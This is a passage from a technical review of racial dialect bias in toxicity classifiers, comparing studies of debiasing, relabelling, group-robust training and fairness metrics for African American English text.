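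### Weaknesses of the typo control

No native speaker wrote or checked the dialect prompts. The researchers instead had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into SAE. OpenAI's moderation service gave the original and the back-translation the same verdict in 98.9% of cases, and an automated comparison of content found the same meaning in 98.5%.

This check can miss changes in tone. In one example, GPT-5.4 translated "exhausted" as "tired as hell". A model translating that back into formal English could easily write "exhausted" again, and the pair would pass even though the filter had scored a cruder text. Models also don't always interpret the dialect correctly. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) found that earlier models interpreted "ain't" and double negatives correctly but had trouble with features that look the same in both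 varieties but differ slightly in meaning.

The translations also changed the style. Prompts for image generators are often lists of photographic terms, and in one Chicano English example, "indoor candid food portrait" became "inside the house". NSFW-T may have been reacting to casual writing, whatever the dialect. A casual SAE version of each prompt would have tested this, but the researchers did not include one.

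The typos are also an imperfect match because they damage words but seldom introduce new ones, whereas a dialect translation replaces whole phrases. The researchers also matched the distances using only CLIP, but NSFW-T uses a different language model, DistilBERT. Two texts that are equally far from the original by CLIP's measure may not be equally unfamiliar to DistilBERT.

Earlier work on language models avoids some of these problems. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly models associated a text's writer with negative stereotypes, such as "lazy". Their noisy text contained random changes to whole words as well as letters. They also used the models they were testing for prejudice to measure perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

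The noisy SAE text was harder for the models to predict than AAE but evoked weaker stereotypes. GPT-2's average perplexity was 882 on noisy SAE and 339 on AAE. Across the three types of model tested, the stereotypes were about twice as strong for AAE (0.097) as for noisy SAE (0.048), where zero means no association. If unfamiliarity caused the prejudice, the noisy text should have evoked the stronger stereotypes.

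Hofmann and colleagues also tested single dialect features, and the results are hard to explain by unfamiliarity alone. Sentences such as "she be drinking", where "be" marks a habit, clearly evoked the stereotypes (0.111). A similar but invented error, "he am going", did not (−0.005). "Finna" evoked them about twice as strongly as "fixin to", a Southern expression with the same meaning.

These tests used old models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5), but *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* found a similar difference between dialect and noise in newer ones. Both studies asked models to judge the writer, though, and a model that rates a writer as lazy will not necessarily classify the text as abusive.

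For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions on mathematics, logic, planning and programming, and the rewrites were checked for meaning. They then added typos to the SAE questions until these were at least as hard for a model to predict as the AAE versions. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium, still gave fewer correct answers to the AAE questions than to misspelled SAE questions of similar perplexity. So even dialect written by people caused more errors than its unfamiliarity would predict. But the models were answering reasoning questions, and the reasons for their errors may not apply to moderation.

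### Grammar or vocabulary?

If classifiers do react to AAE itself, the repair depends on which features they react to. Engineers could collect harmless examples of a few swear words if those words cause most of the false positives, but if grammar causes them, the repair would have to cover far more of the dialect.

*Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) examined this with two BERT classifiers, one trained on the Davidson dataset and one on the part of the Founta dataset that was still available. The researchers applied both to 50,000 tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' model had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. In about 6,000 tweets with swear words, they used a program to replace those words with milder ones of similar meaning, then compared the labels before and after.

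| Classifier and label | All AAE tweets | Tweets with swear words | Same tweets, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, hateful | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Rewording removed four-fifths of the "hateful" labels but only a third of the "offensive" ones and a quarter of the "abusive" ones. Some of the remaining labels may be due to poor rewording, since only 78% of the 50 tweets checked had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. But if those 50 were representative, the Davidson classifier must have flagged more than half of the well-reworded tweets, even if it also flagged every badly reworded one.

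Dialect does not obviously explain these remaining flags. The classifier called 64.1% of the reworded tweets offensive but only 28.5% of all the AAE tweets, and both sets are in AAE. People may swear more when they are insulting someone, and a tweet that insults someone is still an insult when "butt" replaces a ruder word. Nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse, so some of the flags may have been correct.

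The study also can't show how much of the gap between AAE and SAE comes from swearing. The researchers would have had to reword SAE tweets too and see whether their flags fell by as much. But the results fit the earlier finding by Davidson and colleagues that much of the gap shrinks or disappears among tweets containing the same word.

To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues listed words and phrases typical of four categories of AAE grammar, such as "they was", "he be" and "don't never". The Davidson classifier labelled between 25.4% and 28.7% of the tweets in each category offensive, about the same as the 28.5% for all AAE tweets. They conclude that these grammatical patterns have little effect.

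This is a weak test, because the comparison group was also in AAE. If AAE grammar raised the scores of all 50,000 tweets, those with a listed phrase would not score noticeably higher than the rest. The list is also short and includes "gonna" and "wanna", which speakers of many varieties use. One of the four categories had only 138 tweets. The researchers recommend comparing these constructions with their SAE equivalents.

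Other evidence, such as the "she be drinking" result, suggests that grammar can matter. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, using rules to add AAE grammar to the SAE questions lowered accuracy, and adding more features generally lowered it further. But the speakers' own versions lowered it more, apparently in part because they included everyday phrases that the rules didn't cover, such as "wrap it up" for "encode the answer".

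Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech in tweets, film reviews and interviews. They found that texts with more of these expressions generally got higher toxicity scores, even after allowing for parts of speech and types of vocabulary. Leaving out every text with a swear word made no significant difference, which seems to contradict the idea that swearing is the main cause of the higher scores.

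However, the dictionary doesn't separate the dialects well. Its expressions appeared about as often per sentence in interviews with white speakers from Ohio as in interviews with African Americans. Many of the matches must therefore be ordinary English words, so a link between the number of matches and toxicity is weak evidence about AAE.

Resende and colleagues also give an example without swearing. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.76. The second version could have scored higher because it suggests a dialect or because its spelling is odd, and a single pair isn't enough to tell which.

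### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would need pairs written by speakers, as in the reasoning study, but with grammar and vocabulary varied separately. AAE speakers could rewrite each of several hundred harmless SAE comments in three ways: with AAE grammar only, with AAE vocabulary only, and with both. If $e_{00}$ is the FPR for the originals, $e_{10}$ for AAE grammar alone, $e_{01}$ for AAE vocabulary alone and $e_{11}$ for both, the effects are

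$$\text{grammar} = e_{10} - e_{00}, \qquad \text{vocabulary} = e_{01} - e_{00}$$
$$\text{extra effect of combining them} = e_{11} - e_{10} - e_{01} + e_{00}$$

Suppose the four rates are 5%, 7%, 20% and 30%. Grammar alone adds 2 points and vocabulary alone adds 15, but together they add 25, which is 8 more than the sum of the separate effects. A study that changed only one feature at a time would miss those 8 points.

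Two more versions of each comment would serve as controls, one in casual SAE and one with invented errors like "he am going". The version with invented errors should be as surprising as the AAE version, as measured with the classifier under test rather than another model. The speakers should come from several regions and age groups, because AAE varies between them, as *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) points out. They should also rewrite harmful comments, so that the test covers missed harm as well as over-flagging.

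Kim, Choi and Kim reduced the gap by retraining a classifier on more dialect text, but retraining can't replace this experiment, because extra examples would both make the dialect familiar and weaken any false association with toxicity. If the invented errors raised the FPR as much as AAE did, training on noisy text would be a sensible repair. If casual SAE raised it as much, the classifier would be penalising informal writing, and AAE speakers would suffer to the extent that they write informally. A larger rise for AAE than for either control would be strong evidence that the classifier penalises the dialect itself.

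## Do robustness methods shrink the gaps when tested?

Two experiments most directly test whether a change in training improves how classifiers treat dialect, and their results seem to conflict. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* reports that general debiasing methods did little for people who write in African American English, and that changing about 1% of the labels did more. In *Not Safe for All*, a gap between dialects almost disappeared once a classifier had trained on a few dozen dialect examples, with or without a robustness method. The results probably conflict because human annotators supplied the labels in one experiment and a copying rule supplied them in the other.

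### Debiasing a classifier with biased labels

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing*, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues used the Founta dataset of tweets. They dropped the spam and merged "hateful" and "abusive" into one toxic class, leaving 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, on this data and tried two kinds of repair that had worked on other language tasks.

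One repair requires the engineer to name the shortcut. A simple "bias-only" model learns to predict toxicity from the shortcut alone, such as the estimated probability that a tweet is in AAE. The full model then trains together with it, and the loss depends on their combined answer:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\{\log p + g(x)\log b\}$$

Here $p$ is the full model's probabilities for "toxic" and "harmless", $b$ is the bias-only model's, and $g(x)$ is a learned number that sets how much the bias-only model counts. Suppose the bias-only model gives an AAE tweet a 90% chance of being toxic, the full model gives it 50%, and $g(x)$ is 1. The combined answer is 90%. If the label is "toxic", that is nearly right, and the full model changes little. If the label is "harmless", the correction to the full model's output is nine times as large. The full model therefore learns mostly from tweets that contradict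 the shortcut. The engineer discards the bias-only model after training.

The other repair removes training examples that look too easy, on the assumption that a model can get those right by using a shortcut, and it doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data, tests them on the rest, discards the examples that most of them get right, and repeats. DataMaps trains the real model once and records how much probability it gives each example's label after every pass through the data. Examples with a steadily high probability are "easy", those with a low one are "hard", and those whose probability fluctuates are "ambiguous". Zhou and colleagues trained new models on a third of the data chosen in each of these ways, and on a random third as a control.

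They measured the false positive rate on African American English tweets in the Founta test set. They also ran each model on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey and counted how many it flagged.

| Training | FPR, AAE tweets | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.84% | 12.61% | 7.24% | 1.74 |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.07% | 12.55% | 7.50% | 1.67 |
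| Random third | 16.67% | 13.24% | 8.28% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 16.84% | 11.64% | 7.32% | 1.59 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 15.99% | 12.17% | 6.75% | 1.80 |
| DataMaps, hard | 13.71% | 11.67% | 6.36% | 1.84 |
| DataMaps, easy | 19.46% | 16.30% | 8.46% | 1.94 |
| Relabelled data | 12.69% | 10.60% | 6.93% | 1.53 |

Of the automatic methods, training on the hard third reduced the false positive rate on AAE tweets the most, by three points. But the racial ratio of flagging rates worsened from 1.74 to 1.84. The model flagged about 0.9 points fewer tweets by each group, which is a proportionally larger drop for white authors because their rate was lower to begin with. The difference between the two groups' rates barely changed, from 5.4 points to 5.3.

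The two tests may disagree because the FPR excludes errors the model learned from its labels, while the flagging rates include them. A filter that prevents only the model's other errors could improve the FPR without changing the racial gap.

The ratios are also too noisy to justify two decimal places. Keeping a random third of the data lowered the ratio to 1.60, even though this should not reduce bias. If the sample reflects the make-up of the survey, only about 1,100 of the 12,000 tweets came from African Americans.

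### What relabelling did

For the last row of the table, Zhou and colleagues changed some labels instead of the training method. They reasoned that an AAE tweet and its translation into white-aligned English should get the same label. They showed GPT-3, a 2020 language model, four example pairs and had it translate the AAE tweets. They then relabeled a tweet as harmless if annotators had marked it toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets.

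The false positive rate on African American English tweets fell to 12.69%, lower than with any debiasing method. The share of flagged tweets fell by 2.0 points for African American authors and 0.3 points for white authors, so the gap shrank from 5.4 to 3.7 points. The F1 score for toxic tweets dropped from 92.3 to 91.6, though the test labels probably have the same bias as the original training labels.

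This is the best evidence in the study that labels matter, but every change relabeled an AAE tweet from "toxic" to "harmless". Making the same change to 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets would probably also have made the model flag less AAE, and the study has no such control. It also doesn't report how much toxic AAE each model missed, so some of the improvement could have come from missing more toxic tweets.

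The translations are another weak point. GPT-3 turned "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" into "Retweet if you like this!", which removes a swear word as well as a dialect expression. The example pairs encouraged this, since "ass" is deleted in several of them. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. The researchers warn against using the procedure in real systems, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and can introduce toxic language. They recommend having people who know the dialect write the translations and labels.

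### The price of ignoring swear words

The drawbacks of debiasing were clearer when the named shortcut was vocabulary. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7% with swear words as the shortcut, and to 90.4% with a longer list that also included identity terms and slurs. The FPR on tweets containing swear words fell from 64.7% to about 44% with either list. But the FPR on tweets with descriptive identity terms such as "gay" rose from 10.2% to 14.0% with the swear-word list and to 11.2% with the longer one.

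When the researchers restored the bias-only models for the test, accuracy returned to almost 94.2%. Swear words therefore help predict these labels, as one would expect if people often swear when they are being abusive. But part of the lost accuracy may be harmless, because annotators who reacted to swear words would have created some of the pattern.

The debiased models did better on a separate set of 3,000 handwritten sentences, in which the toxic ones contain almost no swear words, but none of the models did well. A model that stops relying on swear words does not automatically learn to recognise insults without them.

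### Hiding the dialect from the model

A different approach tries to remove information about dialect from inside the classifier. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a network together with an adversary, a second classifier that uses the network's internal representation of a tweet to guess whether it is in AAE. The two take turns. The adversary gets better at guessing, and then the network adjusts its representation to minimise

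$$\alpha\, L_{\text{toxicity}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{dialect}}$$

where $L_{\text{toxicity}}$ is the ordinary loss and $L_{\text{dialect}}$ is lowest when the adversary's answer is 0.5, a pure guess. With $\alpha = 0.05$, most of the weight went on confusing the adversary.

On the Founta data, the method reduced the rate at which the network wrongly labeled AAE tweets abusive from 20.9% to 17.7%. On 20,000 other AAE tweets, which the researchers assumed to be harmless, the rate fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. On the Davidson data, the rate at which the network wrongly labeled AAE tweets offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. The size of that increase means little, because annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. But the rate also rose slightly on the 20,000 other tweets, from 23.7% to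 24.3%.

Adversarial training did not completely remove dialect information from the network. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, and longer training made the network much worse at detecting abuse. This is unsurprising because annotators had marked 71% of AAE tweets in the Founta test set as toxic, so dialect helps to predict the labels the network is trained to match.

Xia and colleagues report error rates only for tweets in African American English (AAE), so their results cannot show whether the gap with other tweets narrowed. A network that flagged fewer tweets from every group could produce the same figures.

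Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, hid individual words from the classifier instead. A selector chooses which words the classifier receives. A second classifier receives the same words plus the tweet's dialect. If the dialect improves its predictions, training penalises the selector, which then has to choose different words. This is the same idea as invariant risk minimisation, with dialects as the environments.

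With dialects as the environments, Chuang and colleagues' method reduced the FPR on AAE tweets from 16.9% to 14.0% on Zhou and colleagues' version of the Founta data. With types of trigger word as the environments, the FPR on AAE tweets rose to 19.6% instead, although the FPR on tweets with descriptive identity terms fell from 8.4% to 3.4%. Reducing bias against identity terms can therefore make bias against a dialect worse. The gain for AAE may also be slightly overstated, because Chuang and colleagues chose the version of their model with the lowest FPR on validation data among those with an acceptable F1 score. They acknowledge that relabelling and some of the filters did better on dialect, and suggest combining those methods with their own.

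### Teaching the model about dialect

In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) trained a language model to recognise African American English (AAE) as an extra task, hoping it would learn to tell dialect apart from offensiveness. They used about 45,000 posts that people had labelled for five properties, including whether a post is offensive, lewd or directed at a social group. One version of the model learned only offensiveness, another learned all five properties, and each had a counterpart that also learned dialect.

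| What the model learned | FPR, other posts | FPR, AAE posts | Gap | Offensive AAE posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 19.0% | 37.2% | 18.2 | 91.8% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 19.3% | 35.4% | 16.1 | 93.8% |
| All five properties | 18.1% | 33.1% | 15.0 | 93.4% |
| All five and dialect | 18.9% | 35.3% | 16.4 | 93.5% |

The simplest model wrongly flagged fewer AAE posts when it learned dialect, and it also caught more of the offensive ones, which greater leniency alone could not achieve. But the model with the smallest gap learned the other four properties without dialect, and adding dialect widened its gap. The best model still wrongly flagged AAE posts almost twice as often as other posts.

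The dialect labels came from a classifier that was only about 78% accurate on a balanced test. Its errors blur the two groups, which could hide part of the gap and weaken the extra task. Spliethöver and colleagues also treat the human labels as correct, though they concede that annotators may have confused dialect with offensiveness. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) found that success on AAE depends heavily on how the training data were built.

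### Retraining on a few dialect examples

The results are far better in the retraining experiment by Kim, Choi and Kim, which used DistilBERT, a small language model, to screen prompts for image generators. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the share in SAE, dividing the rest among AAE and the four other dialects. They kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training data or the test data, so the model could not do well on the test by memorizing translations of the test prompts.

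They compared average-loss training with two alternatives. Balanced sampling filled each batch equally from 12 groups (six varieties of English, each toxic or harmless) but kept the average loss. GroupDRO used the same balanced batches but minimized the loss of the worst group. Comparing balanced sampling with GroupDRO separates the effect of seeing the dialects more often from the effect of the worst-group objective. The table gives averages over ten runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation between runs after the ±. The FPR gap is the average distance between each dialect's FPR and SAE's, in percentage points.

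| Share of SAE | Training | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 95.04% | 68.17% ± 17.30 | 11.47 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 97.72% | 84.58% ± 19.71 | 5.24 |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 98.70% | 90.79% ± 16.61 | 3.00 |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 98.73% | 91.50% ± 17.23 | 2.93 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.95% | 99.54% ± 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 99% | Balanced sampling | 99.92% | 99.65% ± 0.37 | 0.06 |
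| 99% | GroupDRO | 99.99% | 99.92% ± 0.17 | 0.02 |

Kim, Choi and Kim conclude that most of GroupDRO's benefit comes from balanced sampling. The averages fit that conclusion, since the worst-group objective adds only 0.7 points to worst-group accuracy at 99.5% SAE. But even the benefit of balanced sampling is uncertain, because with each method some runs went well and others collapsed. Its 6.2-point gain over ordinary training has a standard error of about 8 points if the runs are independent.

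The results are unstable because there were so few dialect prompts. Nine-tenths of the 4,616 original prompts is about 4,150, so 0.5% is about 21 dialect prompts, or about two for each combination of dialect and label. GroupDRO cannot reliably estimate a group's loss from two examples. At 99% SAE there were about 42 dialect prompts, and the gap was negligible even with ordinary training. So in this experiment, there was a gap for the robustness methods to repair only when the dialects were almost absent.

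This is an unusually easy task, however. With equal shares of all six varieties, ordinary training scored 99.95% in the worst group, and no classifier comes close to that on real comments. The harmless prompts were image captions that GPT-5.4 had expanded into lists of photographic terms, on instructions to add phrases such as "35mm lens" and "golden hour", while the toxic prompts came from a different collection. A classifier could learn to recognise the photographic style instead of harm, and then flag harmless dialect prompts because translation had weakened that style. The same program also translated both the training and test prompts, so 42 examples may have been enough to learn its patterns, which vary much less than the writing of people who use dialect.

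### Balancing against more elaborate methods

Other benchmarks also suggest that balancing achieves much of what GroupDRO does. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, balanced groups either by sampling rare groups more often or by discarding examples until every group was as small as the smallest. On CivilComments, they defined the training groups by toxicity and by whether a comment mentions any listed identity. Worst-group accuracy was 61.3% with ordinary training, 69.9% with GroupDRO, 72.0% with balanced sampling and 71.8% with discarding, although discarding left only about a fifth of the comments.

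The exception was MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, where GroupDRO reached 78.0% and balanced sampling reached 69.6%. Across four datasets, GroupDRO averaged about two points higher than either kind of group balancing. Balancing is therefore a good first choice, but GroupDRO's worst-group objective is sometimes worth the extra effort.

The balancing method also matters. Idrissi and colleagues tried balancing only toxic and harmless comments in CivilComments, without using identities. Sampling toxic comments more often gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.5%, while discarding harmless ones gave 51.2%, lower than with no balancing. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports similarly large differences between balancing methods on two image datasets, although average accuracy hardly changed.

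*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison, testing 20 methods on 12 datasets of text, images and medical records, with over 10,000 trained models. It distinguishes four kinds of shift. The table gives a text classification example of each, and the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, from rebalancing either the classifier's final layer or the rest of the network, which turns the input into features.

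| Kind of shift | Example | Final layer | Rest of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | "Gay" appears mostly in toxic comments | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | Few training comments are toxic | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Few training comments are in AAE | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | No training comments are in AAE | −0.4 | −0.4 |

These averages suggest that robustness methods should help more with identity terms than with rare dialects. Rebalancing a network's final layer can fix how it weighs features it has already learned, but a network trained on too little of a dialect to learn what the words mean has no useful features to reweight. The claim about dialects is an extrapolation, though, because none of the 12 datasets has dialect groups.

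The gains are also unreliable when nobody has labelled the groups. In that setting, Yang and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on CivilComments at 63.2% with ordinary training, 61.5% with GroupDRO and 51.0% with Just Train Twice. Mildly reweighting toxic and harmless comments gave the best result, 68.6%. GroupDRO had only those two classes, so these results don't show how it performs with identity labels. They do reflect the situation of a platform that doesn't know its users' dialects.

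Newer studies do not agree on the best method. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that retraining only the final layer on weighted examples beat GroupDRO while using fewer group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that GroupDRO generally corrected more than a simpler form of final-layer retraining, and that methods based on explaining the model's decisions corrected more still. The choice of groups may matter as much as the choice of method. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), both GroupDRO and resampling improved fairness with some groupings, but with others they lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups.

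Success on these benchmarks does not guarantee success with other groups. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) applied GroupDRO, invariant risk minimisation, adversarial removal and a related method to court cases from four jurisdictions. The groups were defined by attributes including defendants' gender, applicants' age, region and language, and the test cases were always more recent than the training cases. All these methods used balanced sampling, but none reduced the gaps consistently.

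### Why the two dialect experiments disagree

In the retraining experiment, each dialect prompt kept the label of its SAE original. If the translation preserved the meaning, a harmless prompt stayed harmless, and every added dialect example was correctly labeled. The labels in the Founta data came instead from annotators who judged each AAE tweet without context.

Like GroupDRO, balanced sampling could then amplify the annotators' mistakes. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 SAE posts with correct labels and 1,000 AAE posts, 180 of which annotators have wrongly marked as toxic. In ordinary training, 1.8% of the labels are wrong. If half of every batch is AAE, 9% are wrong, and all of these mistakes push the model toward classifying AAE as toxic.

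A shortage of AAE tweets is also a poor explanation for the bias in the Founta data. Toxic AAE tweets alone made up about a tenth of the tweets that Zhou and colleagues used, whereas 1% was enough to close the gap in the retraining experiment. If a shortage were the main problem, the Founta classifier should not have been biased. Real tweets are harder to judge than machine-translated prompts, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the labels are at fault.

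Neither experiment tested the other's remedy. Zhou and colleagues did not try GroupDRO or balance their batches by dialect, and Kim, Choi and Kim had no biased labels to correct. A decisive test would use posts that AAE speakers wrote themselves and give each post two labels, one from ordinary annotators without context and one from AAE speakers who know the setting. Researchers would apply ordinary training, balanced sampling and GroupDRO to each set of labels, varying the share of AAE posts from almost none to half. They would score every model on new posts against the AAE speakers' labels and report false positives and missed abuse for both dialects, with enough runs to distinguish differences between the methods from chance.

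If balancing closed the gap when training on the ordinary annotators' labels, the training objective would be the main problem. If it closed the gap only when training on the AAE speakers' labels, the data would have to be corrected first. In a cheaper version, researchers could take the existing image prompts, mark a fifth of the harmless dialect prompts in the training data as toxic, leave the test labels unchanged, and see whether balanced sampling and GroupDRO still helped.

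## How a better robustness score can hide a disparity

Studies of repairs usually summarize their results in one number, such as worst-group accuracy or the gap between groups' false positive rates. That number can improve even if the classifier works no better for any group. The classifier can wrongly flag fewer harmless comments but miss more toxic ones, or lose accuracy on the best-served group without gaining any on the others. The number can also hide a disparity if researchers define the groups badly or count only false positives or only false negatives.

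### Errors that move between cells

The clearest example comes from CivilComments and its 16 cells, each of which pairs an identity with a label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents software that finds a classifier's shortcuts without human annotation. A language model proposes patterns, such as frequent use of "you", and writes each one as a short program that can check any comment. The software keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to a label, then edits them out of comments to test whether the classifier's output changes. On CivilComments it found ten patterns, six of which include identity terms.

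The researchers used these patterns to debias BERT with a bias-only model, like the one Zhou and colleagues used. They compared the result with three simpler ways of choosing patterns, one of which picks the single words most strongly linked to a label. For all eight identities mentioned in the comments, the classifier debiased with UNMASK's patterns wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments than the average of the three, but missed more toxic ones. Its accuracy was 0.12 to 6.10 percentage points higher on harmless comments and 0.90 to 5.86 points lower on toxic comments.

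| Training | Worst-cell accuracy | Average over 16 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.97% | 77.67% |
| Debiased, UNMASK's patterns | 65.96% | 77.64% |
| Debiased, single words | 69.34% | 78.07% |

The averages for ordinary training and all four debiased versions lie within 0.6 points of each other. Debiasing with UNMASK's patterns raised the worst cell's score by seven points over ordinary training, but losses in other cells cancelled the gains in the average.

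The ranking by worst cell also depended on which cell was worst for each method. Under ordinary training, the worst cell was toxic comments that mention Christians. The single-word version scored 69.34% on that cell, the same as its worst-cell score. UNMASK's version scored 67.30% on it, which is above its worst-cell score, so a different cell must have been worst in at least some runs.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that their patterns suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly. But a higher threshold would produce the same results, with accuracy rising in every harmless cell and falling in every toxic cell. Accuracy at one threshold can't distinguish between these explanations, but a ranking measure such as BPSN AUC could help.

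An average over cells also gives equal weight to changes that involve very different numbers of errors. If 150 of 1,000 comments that mention an identity are toxic, a six-point gain in accuracy on the harmless comments means 51 fewer wrong flags, while a six-point loss on the toxic ones means nine more misses. Someone still has to decide whether the 51 wrong flags matter more than the nine missed toxic comments.

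Raising worst-cell accuracy can lower precision, which for a toxicity classifier is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic. A classifier that catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones has a worst-cell accuracy of 60% and a precision of 75%. If it becomes more sensitive, catching 75 but wrongly flagging 135, its worst-cell accuracy rises to 75% and its precision falls to 36%.

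### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because the classifier gets better for the worse-served group or because it gets worse for the better-served one. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call it "levelling down" when fairness is achieved by making groups worse off. They object most when the loss helps no one else. The hypothetical classifiers below miss different amounts of the abuse aimed at two groups.

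| Classifier | Missed, group A | Missed, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Levelled down | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Detects nothing | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Better for both groups | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

The only classifier that helps both groups has the largest gap between them. The classifier that detects nothing meets equalised odds perfectly, because its true and false positive rates are zero for both groups.

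Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this limit. Their main results give gaps and AUC but not each group's rates, so when robust training narrowed their small network's true positive gap, readers can't tell whether the network caught more abuse involving the worst-served groups, less involving the best-served, or both. The network's AUC also fell, so a decline for the best-served groups is a real possibility.

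Training that penalises a gap between groups can lower the better rate instead of raising the worse one, because either change satisfies the penalty. Overall accuracy may barely fall. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fair Without Leveling Down* that when researchers define groups by several attributes at once, most examples belong to neither the best-served nor the worst-served group.

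They studied a common measure called differential fairness. If $m_g$ is the share of a group's examples that the classifier gets right, for instance the share of toxic comments it catches, the measure is

$$\log \frac{\max_g m_g}{\min_g m_g}$$

and lower values are supposed to be fairer. A classifier that catches 50% of abuse for one group and 60% for another scores 0.18. One that catches 65% and 95% scores 0.38, so the measure ranks it as less fair although both groups are better off.

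The same thing happened in an experiment on recognising smiling in CelebA photographs. A method that reweights groups during training raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% in the best-served group and from 36% to 39% in the worst-served. Differential fairness still improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34. The improvement is within the variation between runs, but a useful measure would have shown clear harm.

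Maheshwari and colleagues propose a replacement that combines the worst group's error rate with a ratio:

$$\alpha\, e_{\text{worst}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{e_{\text{best}}}{e_{\text{worst}}}$$

A lower score is again supposed to mean a fairer classifier, but the ratio rises towards 1 as the groups become more equal. With $\alpha = 0.5$, error rates of 10% and 40% give a score of 0.325. If the second group's error rate also falls to 10%, the score worsens to 0.55, even though the first group's error rate hasn't changed. Each group's error rate is safer to rely on than either index.

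Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A classifier then gains nothing by becoming worse for the better-served group. In moderation, a minimum catch rate is not enough by itself, because a classifier that flags everything would meet it. The requirement would have to limit both errors:

$$\mathrm{FNR}_g \le a \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{FPR}_g \le b \quad \text{for every group } g$$

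With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, neither a classifier that flags nothing nor one that flags everything would pass. Setting these limits requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and there may be no existing classifier that meets them for some groups.

### Groups with the wrong boundaries

Noisy group labels can make a gap look smaller. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts by Black authors and 10% of those by white authors, and both groups have the same number of harmless posts. If a proxy such as location puts a random fifth of each group's posts in the other group, the measured rates are 26% and 14%. The measured gap is then 12 points, although the true gap is still 20.

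Mistakes that depend on how people write, such as those of a dialect model, can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. An improvement on dialect also may not carry over to race. One of the filters that Zhou and colleagues tested lowered false positives on AAE tweets but widened the ratio between the rates at which Black and white authors' tweets were flagged.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, calculated how far a fairness guarantee can weaken when some group labels are wrong. Let $\gamma_g$ be the share of group $g$'s true members whom the labels place in another group, and suppose the labels leave the group's size unchanged. A classifier that meets a fairness limit on the labelled groups can then exceed that limit on the true groups by at most $\gamma_g$.

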